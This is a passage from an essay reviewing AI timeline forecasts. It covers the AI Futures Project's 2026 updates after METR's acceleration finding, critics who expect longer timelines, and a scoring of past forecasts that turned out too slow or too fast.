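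The project's forecasts have moved in both directions since. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. The largest change came on 10 November 2026, after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that superintelligence, defined at the start as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

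METR's report was their biggest piece of evidence. They calculate that AI progress is now about 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their own computer model gave a probability of less than 4% for a speed-up that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues used METR's result to filter the model, running it with many combinations of uncertain inputs and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median arrival date for the superhuman researcher in these runs is February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. But all the runs they kept come from a part of the model's range that had a very low probability under the model. If the model was wrong about the speed-up, it may also be wrong about what follows, and they reached no firm conclusion about why it had failed.

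Their simpler calculations give later dates. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs gives late 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. These dates are fairly close, but nearly all the calculations rely on information from the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than if each used separate data.

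In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are reacting too strongly to METR's findings, which he had earlier largely endorsed. His first objection is that the findings concern only AI research. People who expect superintelligence late often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think that progress in other fields will then have to wait for real-world data. METR collected no evidence on the step from automated AI research to progress in other fields. Lifland and colleagues treat that step as one more milestone of AI research, so their 35–65% estimate depends on an assumption that their main evidence doesn't test.

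Tadepalli also thinks that extra computing for experiments may explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. He calculates that if the supply grew at twice its usual rate, this alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. He also doubts the staff's reports of how much AI helps them, because a company whose researchers were really seven times as fast with AI would rather fire 98% of them than give it up. When OpenAI asked its researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest models rather than go back to the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers a speed-up of about 1.3-fold from this answer. He accepts that the true figure is probably higher, because his inference leaves out any help GPT-5.2 itself had provided.

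Other forecasters also shortened their timelines, though not always by as much as the AI Futures Project. Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away and now expects it by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. Earlier in the year, Greenblatt had raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

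### Forecasters who expect decades

Erdil is the most prominent forecaster who accepts the importance of computing power and still expects a long wait. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and he told Patel the same month that it would be around 2045. In a podcast with Barnett at Epoch AI that year, he said 30 years, though that was for AI that could do any job that can in principle be done remotely. He does not seem to have published a new date since the advances of 2026.

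Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company with Erdil, described one way to get such dates in the same interview with Patel. He counts the major abilities that AI has acquired, such as playing complex games, using language, and reasoning about mathematics and code. One has arrived about every three years, or for every thousandfold increase in the computing used for training. If AI needs three more, perhaps including the ability to act coherently over long periods, they would take nine years by the first measure and a billionfold increase in computing by the second. But Besiroglu thought the world economy could afford only another thousand- to ten-thousandfold increase. As with Davidson's trials, the answer depends heavily on the unit, and nobody knows how many abilities are left.

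Erdil expected a slow arrival mainly because AI had improved much less at carrying out long plans than at mathematics. Ordinary jobs depend on planning, and he saw no clear trend in it to extrapolate. Agents have since completed week-long research projects, which is the kind of progress he hadn't seen, but the specialists who judged the projects didn't find them good enough.

He has also been open about his mistakes. In a November 2023 discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo, he expected AI to take about twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he thought the leading AI companies might have yearly revenue of $30 billion or $100 billion in ten years. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at the higher rate, and he had shortened his forecast for remote work from 40 years to 30.

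Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defends this view as correct until some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive improvement.

### How AI forecasts have fared

Many well-known forecasts of AI progress have been too slow. If Anyone Builds It recounts that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. AI won gold in July 2025. In 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that in 2033. These forecasts are several years old, but a 16-year shift within two years suggests that the first one deserved little weight.

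In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of more recent forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances that the leaders said would take six months typically took six to 18 months.

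| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a major open mathematical problem around 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
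| Superforecasters: $90 billion of yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd scored these forecasts in October, though most were for the end of the year. A forecast that is too slow can be proven wrong as soon as AI passes the predicted level, but one that is too fast can't be proven wrong until its deadline. Scoring early therefore finds more forecasts that were too slow. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may still prove too high. Early scoring doesn't explain errors as large as the one about mathematics, where the median forecast was 28 years late.

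Forecasts have also been badly wrong in the other direction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did, but hospitals still train them. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. Waymo did open a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

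AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records the radiologist forecast as a miss, along with Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and forecasts by Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Of its five settled forecasts, only the one about the mathematical olympiad came true. Five is a very small sample, and the site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions. It also has the opposite bias to Todd's scoring, because predictions of early dates reach their deadlines first.

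Several of the forecasts that were too slow were about tests and well-defined problems, while Hinton's and Musk's were about AI replacing people in a job. Todd was right to expect little effect on employment by now, even though he underestimated what AI could do. The effect may have been small because jobs involve much more than what a test measures, as Erdil argues, and because regulators and employers take time to trust a machine. Superintelligence is defined by ability, not adoption, so the forecasts about tests are more relevant to it, but tests leave out many of the abilities it would need.

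The scenario in *AI 2027* was also too fast, but its error was smaller than that of many cautious forecasts, which were too slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Many experts' timelines grew longer during 2025 before shortening again in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026).

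#### Demanding a method or following a trend

We can't tell from the published scores whether people who wanted a described method before believing in a capability have made worse forecasts than people who followed trends, because the scores record what each person predicted and not why. Superforecasters did badly on AI, but they usually start from how often similar things have happened, which is different from asking for a method. Critics who do ask for one, such as Davies and Newport, criticise other people's dates more than they make dated predictions of their own.

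Trend-followers did better than most in Todd's comparison, but they also often expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026. Both needed a way to know which trend to extend more than they needed a description of the coming methods.

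In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who predicted the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, which is suggestive, but anyone who extended the trend in driverless cars in 2016 would have been wrong. Progress was also unusually fast in the eighteen months that Todd scored, which makes the forecasts of anyone who expected a lot look better. To compare the two approaches properly, someone would have to ask forecasters in advance both when they expect a capability and whether they know of a method for it, then track the answers through periods of fast and slow progress.
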